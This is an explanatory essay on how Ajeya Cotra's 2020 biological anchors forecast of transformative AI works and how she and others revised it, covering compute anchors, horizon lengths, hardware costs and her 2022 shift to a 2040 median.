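# Revisions of the biological anchors forecast of transformative AI since 2020

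## The 2020 forecast and the inputs that can be revised

The biological anchors forecast estimates when an AI developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) used the computation done by a human brain and by animal brains over the course of evolution as her guide, and estimated a median of about 2050. She was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. Her report circulated as an unfinished draft, with a spreadsheet in which readers could enter their own numbers. Two years later she moved her own median to about 2040, and other people's versions range from about 2030 to about 2090. Most of that spread comes from a few inputs. Some comes from changes to the model, and some from confusion over what the 2020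 dates referred to.

TAI here means AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now, doubling every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five. Cotra explained this definition in 2021 to Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety. The model could be worse than humans at some tasks and superhuman at others, as long as widespread use of its copies sped up growth by that much.

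### How much compute the training would take

The forecast has two halves. The first is an estimate of how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and the second is an estimate of the year in which somebody could pay for that many. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and training compute is the total number of FLOP a developer uses to train a model. In a later report that extends the framework, Open Philanthropy explained that "methods of 2020" allows experts of 2020 two to five years to experiment with the new quantity of compute and design the training run.

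Nobody had trained such a model, so nobody could measure the first number. Cotra approached it through six hypotheses, or anchors, each of which ties the requirement to some biological quantity. Three of them begin with the human brain as a machine that runs at a certain speed, about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on her central estimate. She supposed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, 10¹⁶ FLOP for each subjective second (a second of the model's experience when it runs at human speed), because the things engineers design tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. From the running speed she inferred the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Existing neural networks keep a roughly fixed ratio between computation and parameters, and this gave a figure of about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. The parameter count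 in turn determines how much data the training requires:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points, where K and α come from how data needs grew with model size in past experiments (α was about 0.8). H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds per data point.

Cotra tried the formula on a smaller problem, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a network somewhat smaller than a mouse brain, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, and a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds. With K at 1,700, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ data points. Multiplying that by the horizon and the FLOP per subjective second gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. She was therefore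 not surprised that nobody had shown such a model, and did not take its absence as evidence that the methods could not produce one.

### Effective horizon length

Effective horizon length is the average subjective time a model must process to get one useful unit of training feedback. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, so its horizon is about a second. A model that plays a ten-minute game of StarCraft and gets feedback at the end on whether it won has a horizon of up to ten minutes. She also gave Filan the extreme case of an animal that lives for some years and whose only feedback is whether it reproduced.

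The words "on average" matter because a hard task may consist mostly of skills that a model can learn over short spans. A typical game of DOTA, a multiplayer battle game, takes about twenty minutes, but OpenAI's system became a strong player with a horizon of about two minutes. It was so good at fast combat that its mediocre long-range strategy hardly hurt it.

The horizon length, H, worried Cotra more than any other input. She thought every value from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible, and H multiplies the whole requirement, so the choice changes the answer by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Her argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly machine learning models learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on the equivalent of some 3,000 years of text and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every language-based job.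 A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as humans do, and humans owe that ability to natural selection over many generations, each months or years long. Telling which of two similar models learns better might therefore also take months or years of experience.

But she also listed several ways researchers might shorten the horizon. They could train a model to imitate experts, or have people reward behaviour that usually leads to good results later. They could break long reasoning into short steps and train on the steps. Skills learned over minutes might also transfer to tasks that take days. How much any of this would help depended on quantities nobody knew. In one toy calculation, a fraction of the training data goes to skills on the shortest timescale, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. With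 a fraction of 0.2, the effective horizon is about 4.4 years, and with 0.8 it is fifteen minutes.

She dealt with the uncertainty by dividing the range into three parts. The short horizon anchor covers one second to about 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds. The medium horizon anchor covers about 17 minutes to about twelve days, with a median of roughly nine hours. The long horizon anchor covers about twelve days to 32 years, with a median of about one year.

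### The other anchors and the weights

The remaining anchors rely less on existing neural networks, or not at all. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the roughly one billion seconds between birth and peak productivity. The result is only 10²⁴ FLOP, which she shifted upwards by a factor of about a thousand, partly because models already needed far more data than a human sees in a lifetime. The evolution anchor is the total computation of all animal brains since the first neurons. It multiplies about 10¹⁶ seconds by about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, the combined rate for all the animals alive at any one time, most of them tiny. The genome anchor keeps the long horizon and a model that takes as much computation to run as the brain, but sets the parameter count at 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. The reasoning is that evolution searched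 over compact genomes and never directly over large brains.

She then gave each anchor a probability. The table lists these probabilities and two other inputs: how fast better algorithms reduce the requirement, and the most they can ever reduce it.

| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Requirement halves every | Cap on algorithmic gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 2 orders of magnitude |
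| Short horizon neural network | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 2 orders of magnitude |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 orders of magnitude |
| Medium horizon neural network | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 orders of magnitude |
| Long horizon neural network | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 4 orders of magnitude |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 5 orders of magnitude |

The weights add up to 90%. The other 10% covers the possibility that training would take more compute than even the evolution anchor allows, in which case Cotra assumed that TAI does not arrive this century. The weighted mix of the anchors is the compute requirement distribution, which spans about 22 orders of magnitude, according to the figure she gave Filan.

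Training AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system, took about 10²³ FLOP and roughly $1 million. If a transformative model cost no more than that to train, some company would presumably have trained one already. Cotra therefore set the probability of requirements that low to zero and reduced the probability of higher ones by a penalty that fades out by 10²⁷ FLOP. This adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short horizon anchor's, and barely changed the other anchors.

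The weights rest on judgement. Cotra took the long horizon anchor as a cautious default and gave an 80% probability that that much compute or less would suffice. She thought the medium horizon most likely because the shortcuts might well take two or three orders of magnitude off a horizon of months, but were less likely to take off five or six. She gave the genome anchor less credit because it implied that the video game learner would have cost a few million dollars, and no such learner had appeared despite various attempts. She told Filan that most of the criticism she received concerned the weights, and she thought that appropriate. When she tried equal weights, the median and the probability of TAI within thirty years hardly moved, but the probabilities for the next five and ten years were quite different. The weights are therefore less reliable for estimating the chance of early arrival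 than for estimating the median.

### When a developer could afford it

The second half of the model turns a quantity of FLOP into a year. A training run becomes affordable in the first year in which

spending × FLOP per dollar ≥ 2020 requirement ÷ algorithmic gains

Willingness to spend is the most that any developer would pay for the compute of a single training run. She put it at $1 billion in 2025, about a thousand times the cost of AlphaStar. She assumed it would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the largest national economy, and after that grow only as fast as that economy, at 3% a year.

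A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. She chose this rate as a compromise, because prices had halved every three to four years between 2008 and 2018, but the faster pace of Moore's law had lasted much longer, and a new Nvidia chip seemed to show the pace recovering. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that this rate departs too far from the recent record, and puts the chance that her hardware milestones are too optimistic at about 80%.

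Her main evidence on algorithmic progress was a 2020 measurement by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. All of her own estimates assumed slower progress, with halving times of two to three and a half years, a choice that later drew heavy criticism.

In a rough calculation for 2040, spending has doubled seven and a half times since 2025, to about $180 billion. Compute prices have halved eight times since 2020, so a dollar buys about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the largest affordable run is nearly 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Algorithmic gains have reduced the short horizon median from 10³¹ to about 10²⁹ FLOP, well below that limit. The medium horizon median has fallen a thousandfold to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is still too expensive by a factor of six or seven. By the same calculation, a developer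 could afford it in the mid-2040s.

The caps affect the forecast more than their place in the last column of the table suggests. At her halving times, algorithmic gains would reach their caps between about 2040 and the early 2050s, depending on the anchor. After that, only cheaper hardware and larger budgets bring the date closer, and she expected hardware prices to level off too, after about fifty years. Doubling the speed of algorithmic progress in the spreadsheet without changing the caps therefore produces the same total gains, only earlier. The caps also explain why the model's curves flatten towards 2100. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* treats this flattening as mainly an artefact of the assumed limits. It also notes that under the evolution anchor alone, the probability reaches 50% only around 2090.

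The model treats the compute requirement as a distribution but the price, spending and algorithm inputs as single numbers, so its probability curve leaves out any uncertainty about those inputs. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes this its central criticism, which is fair as regards the curve. However, Cotra called these inputs tentative, urged readers to replace them, and published conservative and aggressive settings alongside her best guess. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the probability of transformative AI by 2036 is 2% under the conservative inputs, 18% under the best guess and 45% under the aggressive ones, and the conservative median is 2090. The 2020 forecast therefore already included most of the range of dates that later versions produced.

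### Model output, personal view and arrival

Writers who cite "the 2020 forecast" may mean any of several figures. With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the model gives a median of about 2052 for transformative AI. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, an analysis of forecasts from a tournament on existential risk, gives the same output as a probability of about 46% by 2050. Cotra's stated view was a probability of about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. She based it on both the model and considerations the model leaves out, and she told Filan that her own distribution was somewhat wider than the model's. In 2020 the two medians were so close that confusing them did little harm, but the confusion matters when someone compares a person's revised median with the model's output under new inputs.

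The curve gives the probability that the necessary compute is affordable by a given year, which Cotra used as a proxy for the arrival of TAI. TAI could come sooner if a collection of specialised models, perhaps with some conventional programming, transformed the economy before any single model could. It could come later if developers could afford the compute but lacked suitable data or training environments. The longest training runs might also take years, a delay she did not include, though she suspected it would be modest for all but the most expensive anchors.

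Holden Karnofsky, her colleague at the time, insisted on the distinction in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, a response to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Karnofsky argued that much of Yudkowsky's attack concerned assumptions about how TAI will come about that the report does not make, and the link between the report's compute estimates and anyone's overall timelines. Yet in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, his summary for lay readers on Cold Takes, Karnofsky treated the curve as a rough probability of arrival. This shortcut is defensible if the reasons for earlier and later arrival about cancel out, which has to be judged outside the model.

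A forecast of this kind can change in three ways. The simplest is a re-run, which puts new inputs into the same spreadsheet and again produces a date when the required compute becomes affordable. A forecaster can also change the structure. Tom Davidson's extension, for instance, keeps a similar compute requirement but replaces the fixed growth rates with a model of how investment and AI itself drive them. Finally, a forecaster can directly revise the forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, either because its definition has become easier to meet or because the performance of actual AI systems now seems better evidence than the computation in a brain.

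## Cotra's 2022 revision: an easier target and shorter training horizons

In August 2022 Cotra published new personal probabilities for transformative AI: about 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had given 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. The new figures were her overall judgement after two more years of thinking about AI, not the result of running her spreadsheet again. She called them volatile and wrote that significant further changes would not surprise her. In 2020, too, she would have given noticeably different figures on another day or in answer to a differently worded question.

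The difference between Cotra's personal probability and the model's output matters most for the early years. The 2020 model gave about an 8% chance that somebody could afford the necessary compute by 2030. Cotra thought that this overstated the chance of TAI in 2030, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which sets her forecasts beside those of several other groups. Her 2022 forecast of 15% for 2030 was about twice the model's figure.

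### The size of the change

Cotra measured her change of mind about 2036 with a likelihood ratio, which compares the odds before and after. A probability of 15% corresponds to odds of 0.15 to 0.85, and one of 35% to odds of 0.35 to 0.65:

(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3

In her view, everything she had observed or worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely in a world where TAI arrives by 2036 as in one where it does not. The same calculation for 2050, where she went from 50% to 60%, gives a ratio of only 1.5, so she had changed her mind mostly about the next fifteen years.

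Her forecast also became narrower. Her 2020 forecast gave a 10% probability of TAI by 2032 and 60% by 2064, a span of about 32 years. Her 2022 forecast reached the same probabilities in 2026 and 2050, a span of about 24 years. She used the range from 10% to 60% rather than the more usual 25% to 75% because she thought the early dates mattered more and were easier to reason about. If most of the models that led her to expect TAI fairly soon were wrong, she would fall back on simple priors, and her probability would climb very slowly towards 75%.

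The ratio is hard to interpret because "TAI by 2036" did not mean the same thing in both years. Between the two forecasts, Cotra lowered her requirements for what a transformative system must be able to do, as the next part explains. Some of the factor of three may therefore reflect an easier target, and only the rest a belief that AI will reach a given level of ability sooner.

### Whether the probabilities fit together

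The table shows the probability that the update's figures imply for each period, as readers soon worked out for themselves. It includes the 10% by 2026 that Cotra mentioned when she described how her forecast had narrowed.

| Period | Probability that TAI arrives in it | Average per year | Chance in the period if TAI has not arrived before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2026 | 10% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 2026–2030 | 5% | 1.3% | 6% |
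| 2030–2036 | 20% | 3.3% | 24% |
| 2036–2040 | 15% | 3.8% | 23% |
| 2040–2050 | 10% | 1.0% | 20% |

The yearly probability halves in the late 2020s and then more than doubles, and several commenters found this hard to justify. One suggested lowering the 2026 figure to 5%, and another suggested keeping the 10% but moving it to 2027 or 2028. A reply that is apparently Cotra's own conceded that the number looked a bit too high and that 2027 or 2028 was tempting, but added that such intuitions change from day to day. Somebody else tried to defend the early bump on the grounds that the growth of compute might run out of room before 2026. That fits badly with Cotra's own picture, in which spending can keep growing for another two decades. The 10% is better seen as a loose remark than as part of the forecast. (The year 2026 came without anything like a tenfold increase in economic growth, which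 is only weak evidence against a forecast that gave it one chance in ten.)

The drop after 2040 is more serious, because it follows from the main figures. One commenter calculated that the yearly probability falls from 3.75% before 2040 to 1% after, and argued that if TAI had not arrived by 2040, its chance of arriving in the next ten years should be much higher than the 20% Cotra's numbers imply. Another commenter thought the 23% chance for the four years after 2036 was too high.

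Cotra replied that a few years of high yearly probability followed by many years of low probability is not in itself a bad sign. Spending on large training runs was rising quickly, which was easy because it started from a low level. TAI might arrive during this boom. If it did not, then at some point in the 2040s or 2050s developers would be paying tens of billions of dollars to train models and would struggle to keep raising that amount. With inputs growing more slowly, the cumulative probability of TAI would also rise more slowly.

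Her 2020 inputs contain the same slowdown, because spending reaches its ceiling in the early 2040s and algorithmic gains start to hit their caps at around the same time. But, as the commenter reasonably replied, one would have to be quite sure the slowdown comes right around 2040. Anyone unsure of its date should spread it over a couple of decades, which would make the yearly probability decline gradually. Cotra's plan to fall back on simple priors also supports a gradual decline, since each year without TAI would count a little more against the models that predicted it early. She admitted that she had not worked the sums out exactly. Her figures can be read as a few rough points on a smooth curve, and smoothing them would leave the median close to 2040.

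Cotra's 2020 forecast did not account for events that might halt the normal progress of AI research. One reader argued that regulation could be such an event, because chip factories cost billions of dollars to build and governments can easily control them. If regulation delayed TAI by twenty years, forecasts that assumed no such delay would look poor in hindsight even if everything else in them was right. Others expected governments to react too late, or to want the technology for themselves.

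### From automating science to automating AI research

Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, starting with a more specific and somewhat lower bar for TAI. While writing the 2020 report, she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. Such a model would give the world many more scientists, who would speed up technological progress, and that progress would pay for still more of them. This reasoning led her to the definition she gave Filan in 2021, an economy that grows ten times faster.

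By 2022 she thought that a model could start a similar process by automating most of the work in machine learning research and engineering, provided that this made AI progress many times faster. The resulting AI systems could then automate science and everything else. In her deliberately simple example, human researchers would need about ten more years to learn how to train an AI scientist, but only about one year if they suddenly got AI developers that made the whole field ten times faster.

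The lower bar affects the forecast in two ways. One is the time saved in the example, which does not depend on the AI scientist becoming cheaper to train. The amount saved depends on how early the AI developers arrive. If they arrive when ten years of work remain, they save nine years, but if only two years remain, they save less than two.

The other effect is to lower the compute needed to train the first transformative model. Automating one field should be easier than automating all of them, so Cotra expected an appreciably smaller model to be enough. In her formula, a smaller model needs both fewer FLOP per subjective second and less training data. For illustration, if the model could be ten times smaller than she had assumed, with the usual ratio of computation to parameters, the FLOP per second would fall by a factor of 10 and the data by a factor of 10^0.8, or about 6, so the training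 run would take about 60 times less compute. She also believed that AI development is easier than most fields to learn over short horizons, which reduces the requirement further.

The medians of 2050 and 2040 can be treated as forecasts of the same event only if an AI that automates AI research soon leads to one that automates science. If that takes about a year, the old and new targets give nearly the same date, and the revision brings the tenfold growth forward by about a decade. If it takes ten years, a model could meet the new target in 2040 while the growth still came in 2050, as Cotra originally expected.

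Some readers doubted that good automated programmers would lead to an explosive feedback loop. Cotra had pointed out that machine learning offers a fairly clear-cut space to search, made up of small changes to a network's architecture, to the loss function that scores its errors and to the algorithm that adjusts it. AI systems could try many such changes by brute force. One commenter agreed that this would bring progress, perhaps a substantial amount, but suspected that it would soon use up the easy improvements. A learning algorithm that needs far less data than current ones might be enough to reach automated science, but nobody knows where to look for it, so brute force seems less suited to finding it. The commenter asked for evidence that small changes could add up to a tenfold gain in efficiency or more, enough to make models with medium and long horizons affordable. Cotra assumed such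 gains in her example of ten years shrinking to one.

Another reader thought that the ability to automate AI development sounded like a "deep core of intelligence", an idea Cotra had rejected in the same update. Its proponents expect AI systems to become general quite suddenly, once somebody stumbles on the right ingredient. Cotra replied that existing coding models already helped with small parts of a researcher's work and that later models would take over larger and more complex parts. She thought this might happen fast, but she did not expect a long period of little change followed by a sudden jump.

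Cotra was also considering whether the new picture left time for safety research. If fairly limited systems speed up research before any system could take over the world, they might have some months or a year to do a great deal of research on how to keep AI under control. She was unsure how realistic this was.

### Compute as a limit on faster research

The example of ten years shrinking to one assumes that AI research is limited by researchers' labour. A commenter on the update objected that compute limits it too, even in many small experiments and especially in work on the largest models. The commenter drew on Cotra's own evidence that AI systems were improving faster than forecasters expected on certain benchmarks. The surprise came mainly from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Google's Minerva had set the record on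 MATH by combining a further-trained version of a very large existing language model with known techniques. DeepMind's Chinchilla had set the record on MMLU. It had the same design as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, and took about as much compute to train, but its developers chose different settings through a careful but conventional analysis. Both results came from applying fairly simple ideas with a huge amount of compute, and replacing the researchers would not have made the computers run faster.

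The commenter agreed that human labour limits some things, such as designing chips and specialised algorithms for very large training runs. But this is a narrow specialism, and companies keep much of the work secret, so an AI system would have less material to learn from.

Suppose half of Cotra's ten years would be spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI developers do everything else instantly. The work would still take five years. It could be done in one year only if waiting took up no more than a tenth of the original time.

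Researchers at the companies seem to think that it accounts for more. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers from leading AI companies considered a scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, giving the companies 900 times as much mental labour for research. The interviewers, from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, concluded that compute for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck, because finding better algorithms often requires expensive experiments. Only five people were interviewed, and they were imagining a situation none of them had seen. Still, they do this work themselves, and the scenario involves far more labour than Cotra's tenfold speed-up would seem to need.

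Tom Davidson, whose own model of AI progress extends Cotra's, discusses the compute bottleneck in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and calls it the best objection to such an explosion. A software intelligence explosion is the feedback loop that Cotra described, but driven by better algorithms rather than more hardware. In economic terms, the objection depends on how well labour can replace compute. If the two are strong complements, like cooks and ovens, adding more of one soon achieves little. If they are good substitutes, a company with an enormous amount of labour could think harder about each experiment and run fewer of them. Economic estimates for other fields suggest strong complements, but Davidson argues that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than those estimates imply.

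The arithmetic above assumes no substitution, so it is too pessimistic if he is even partly right. But his argument depends on the degree of substitution, which nobody has measured well. Data on what AI companies spend on staff and on research compute are patchy, and estimating substitution from them involves a good deal of guesswork. Cotra's lower bar is therefore more convincing as an account of which work AI will automate first than as an estimate of how quickly the rest will follow.

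### Learning new skills efficiently

Cotra's next reason concerned the effective horizon length. In 2020, she had argued for a long horizon mainly because she thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills efficiently.

The obvious way to produce that ability is meta-learning, in which developers train a model on the task of learning. In each episode, the model would master a complex new skill from scratch, such as a hard video game or a new branch of mathematics, and then apply it. Each full episode would provide only one data point. Unless somebody found a shortcut, the horizon would be about as long as a person takes to learn the average skill in the training set. Because Cotra thought a transformative model would need to learn this way, her median for the effective horizon was several subjective hours.

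Cotra wrote in 2022 that she had seen little evidence that this kind of meta-learning needed less compute than she had thought, or that ordinary training could produce human-like efficiency without it. She rejected two counterexamples that people had suggested to her.

One was few-shot learning, in which a language model continues a pattern from a couple of examples in its prompt. Given two English sentences with their French translations, for instance, it will translate a third. But a person who speaks both languages would grasp the pattern almost immediately. The model has also already been trained on both languages, so it has very little left to learn and the horizon is only the time it takes to read the text. Cotra had not seen a language model learn a skill definitely new to it over many rounds of exchange.

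The other was EfficientZero, a system that reached a good level in simple video games after about two hours of play. It learned how each game behaves, for example that a paddle moves left and right, and then searched through possible moves to decide what to do. Cotra argued that the fair comparison is with the 15 to 60 seconds she estimated a person needs to see what is going on in the game. A commenter called that unfair, because the person has years of experience with things that move and collide, and the system began with none. That is true, but it also means that EfficientZero was not a test of meta-learning. A person learns the game quickly because of what they have learned before, and meta-learning is supposed to produce this ability.

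She also described results that would have changed her mind, such as a model trained on many video games that could play a new one decently after a few hours, or a model that did well on language tasks after reading only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime. The absence of such results was consistent with her 2020 report, and she counted it as one of the few near-term predictions from her framework.

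The evidence gave Cotra no reason to think that efficient learning had become easier to achieve, but she now thought the first transformative models might not need it. If their job is to speed up AI development, they can learn it inefficiently because there is so much training data: all the public code on the internet, the private code of AI companies, recordings of what engineers type, and exercises written for the purpose, some by slightly smaller coding models. Code also preserves most of the reasoning that went into it, whereas a biologist's published paper leaves out much of the thinking and many of the trials behind the experiment. A model could train on far more examples than any human programmer sees and then work on similar problems.

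Cotra still expected AI systems to eventually learn entirely new skills efficiently, but only after the less efficient coding models had greatly accelerated AI research. The secrecy around large-scale training somewhat weakens this argument, because the most valuable expertise is the least represented in public code. But a company that trains models can use its own code, which Cotra had included in her list.

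AI systems have since become able to carry out fairly long software tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written in 2026, Cotra reports an estimate that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take skilled people about 12 hours. She does not take the exact number literally, because the test contains few very long tasks and the human times for many of them are guesses. The result fits her expectation that coding ability would come before human-like efficiency in learning. It does not show what horizon the developers used in training, because a model can succeed at a long task after training mostly on short ones.

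### A language model the size of a brain

The third reason was an anchor that Cotra called GPT-N, after OpenAI's language models. In 2020 her short horizon anchor had a median of 32 seconds, and a language model's horizon of about 1 second was at its very edge. In 2022 she gave significant weight to the possibility that a transformative model would take about as much compute to train as an ordinary language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain.

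After training the model to predict text, the developers might improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model gets rewards for good behaviour. Cotra thought this the most likely course, but expected the extra stage to need many orders of magnitude less data than the original training, so it would add little to the total cost.

The median model in her 2020 report needed about 22 trillion data points and ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. At 32 seconds per data point, training takes about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which rounds to the short horizon median of 10³¹. At 1 second, it takes about 2 × 10²⁹.

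At Cotra's 2020 rates for spending, compute prices and algorithms, the effective compute a developer can afford doubles about one and a quarter times a year. The factor of 32 between the GPT-N anchor and the short horizon median is five doublings, so a developer could afford the GPT-N anchor about four years earlier, in about 2031 instead of 2035.

The argument about efficient learning has a larger effect. With the same inputs, a developer could not afford the median training run under the medium horizon anchor until the mid-2040s. Accepting that a short horizon is enough therefore makes the date about ten years earlier, and accepting GPT-N as well makes it another four years earlier. Cotra's median moved ten years earlier in all, partly for other reasons. This is roughly what one would expect if she shifted some of her probability to the anchors that require less compute and left the rest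 where it was.

A commenter questioned whether there was enough text to train GPT-N. By one estimate, about 3.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text were publicly available for training language models, about a seventh of what the median model required. The commenter suggested that developers could add audio, video and human feedback on many kinds of tasks, or use less data and more compute than the cheapest mix. The second option would cost more, which would remove some of the saving that makes the anchor attractive.

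Cotra gave several other kinds of reasons for shorter timelines further down her list, including that compute in 2020 was nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed. She also listed a few reasons for longer timelines, such as the Chinchilla finding that large models need more data than she had estimated. Overall, she thought the reasons for shorter timelines were much stronger.

### Discussion, events and bias

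Cotra attributed the changes largely to thinking more and talking with people, rather than to events in the world. None of her three main reasons relies on a new experimental result. She credited Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, who all research AI and its risks, with helping her see the lower bar or the possibilities of short horizon training. Events contributed somewhat, because larger models kept improving and performance on some benchmarks rose faster than forecasters had expected, but she ranked them lower.

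This makes the revision harder to assess than one based on new data. The argument about automating AI research could have been made in 2020, but Cotra came to find it persuasive only later. A forecaster who weighs arguments evenly should not be able to predict which way further thought will move her. If she talks mainly with people who expect TAI early, however, she will hear more arguments for early TAI, and each may be sound.

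Cotra herself named pressures that could have biased her revision in either direction. A large change would make people doubt how reasonable she had been before, so she had an incentive to move too little, and perhaps to hold out some hope that her original view was right. Other pressures favored shorter timelines. Most of her social circle had accepted short timelines at an emotional level, and for many of its members this probably helped to justify a career devoted to the risks of AI. Her own decisions since 2020 looked even better on the new dates. For two years people had constantly told her that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although almost everyone outside her circle, including economists and machine learning researchers, would probably have said the opposite. She admitted to being less curious about such critics than she ought to be. She also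 spent most of her time picturing worlds in which AI develops quickly. A slow world is harder to imagine because more will have changed by the time TAI arrives, and it is less gripping and gives present decisions less influence.

These remarks came up again in a discussion of *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective that attributes the late date of the 2020 forecast mainly to underestimating algorithmic progress. One commenter suspected that social pressure had helped determine the forecast's conclusion in advance. The commenter found it telling that Cotra's later revision moved in the same direction as the general mood even though, by her own account, events had not driven it, but conceded that the mood changed most when ChatGPT was released, after she had published the revision.

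Someone defended the 2020 report by replying that only one study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, which left Cotra little room to choose a different number. The commenter answered that her 2022 reasons mostly concerned other parts of the model, where a reasonable person could have made choices that gave an earlier date. The commenter is right, and the clearest example is the horizon length, for which Cotra had considered every value from a second to several years plausible. She therefore had room for judgement in 2020, but this does not show that social pressure decided how she used it. Her account of her own biases does not settle the matter either, because it includes reasons to think she revised her forecast too much and reasons to think she revised it too little.

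## Cotra's 2022 revision: hardware, spending and evidence from new models

Cotra moved her median to 2040 mainly because she changed her views on what a transformative model has to do and how much compute its training takes. Most of her other reasons concern the second half of the forecast, which estimates when a developer could pay for that compute. She concluded that a dollar had bought far more FLOP in 2020 than she had assumed, and she expected profitable AI to draw extra money into research. She also considered evidence from two years of new models, and some of it pointed to later dates.

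### What a dollar bought in 2020

The 2020 model starts from 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Cotra based this on the V100, an Nvidia chip that developers could rent for about $1 an hour, and assumed that a training run would achieve about a third of the chip's top speed. At $1 an hour, the figure is equivalent to roughly 2.8 × 10¹³ FLOP of useful work per second. By 2022 she thought her assumptions about the chip, the price and the speed were all too pessimistic. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes her corrections, which the table lists.

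| Assumption | 2020 report | 2022 correction | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | V100 | A100, with two to three times as much compute per dollar | 2.5 |
| Price | Ordinary rental price | Large companies pay two to three times less | 2.5 |
| Utilisation (share of top speed achieved in training) | About a third | Perhaps a half | 1.5 |

The factors multiply to 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4, so a dollar bought nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2020. The low ends of her ranges give a factor of 6, and the high ends give 13.5.

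Cotra thought the V100 would have been a good basis for a 2018 or 2019 estimate. Its successor, the A100, reached the market at about the time she published her report, which mentioned the A100 but used the V100 as its starting point. *A100 vs V100 Deep Learning Benchmarks*, by Lambda, a company that sells A100 servers, gives a rough check on the first factor. The A100 trained language models 2.6 times as fast as the V100 in mixed precision, a common setting that does much of the arithmetic with shorter numbers, but it trained image networks only 1.6 times as fast. These are gains in speed, so they support a factor of 2.5 per dollar only if the two chips cost about the same per hour.

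Cotra's description of her hardware forecasts makes the size of the error less surprising. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that she considered them the estimates in her report most likely to be knowably mistaken. She had not interviewed any hardware experts or read the semiconductor industry's technical forecasts.

She changed only the starting point and still assumed compute prices would halve every 2.5 years. She thought this rate had roughly held since 2020, though she had not looked into it deeply. The corrected projection reaches about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in 2025.

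Keeping the old rate may be slightly too optimistic. In 2020 Cotra expected a one-time gain of about sixfold within five to ten years, as manufacturers adapted chips to deep learning. A factor of three would come from moving data less and a factor of two from arithmetic with shorter numbers. If the A100 had already delivered part of this gain, less of it remained for later years. Gains from utilisation are also limited, since a developer who already gets half of a chip's top speed can at most double their utilisation.

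### How many years the correction is worth

A factor of 9.4 is about 3.2 doublings. If nothing but hardware improved, 3.2 doublings at 2.5 years each would take eight years, but spending and algorithms improve at the same time. For a purely illustrative calculation, suppose that FLOP per dollar and spending each double every 2.5 years and that algorithms halve the requirement every three years:

1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/3 ≈ 1.13 doublings per year

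3.2 / 1.13 ≈ 2.8 years

The 2.5-year doubling time for spending is an average over the whole period from 2025. Cotra accepted this figure when she reviewed *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. With the two-year doubling time she expected at first, the correction is 2.6 years.

Having nearly ten times as much compute per dollar makes dates in the late 2020s and the 2030s about three years earlier, but it moves later dates by more. In Cotra's 2020 model, spending reaches its ceiling in the early 2040s and then grows by only 3% a year. Once algorithmic gains have also reached their cap, affordable compute doubles only 0.44 times a year, and the same correction makes dates about seven years earlier. The shift for the median requirement of the medium horizon anchor is between these two figures. That requirement became affordable in the mid-2040s on the 2020 inputs, and becomes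 affordable by about 2040 with the correction.

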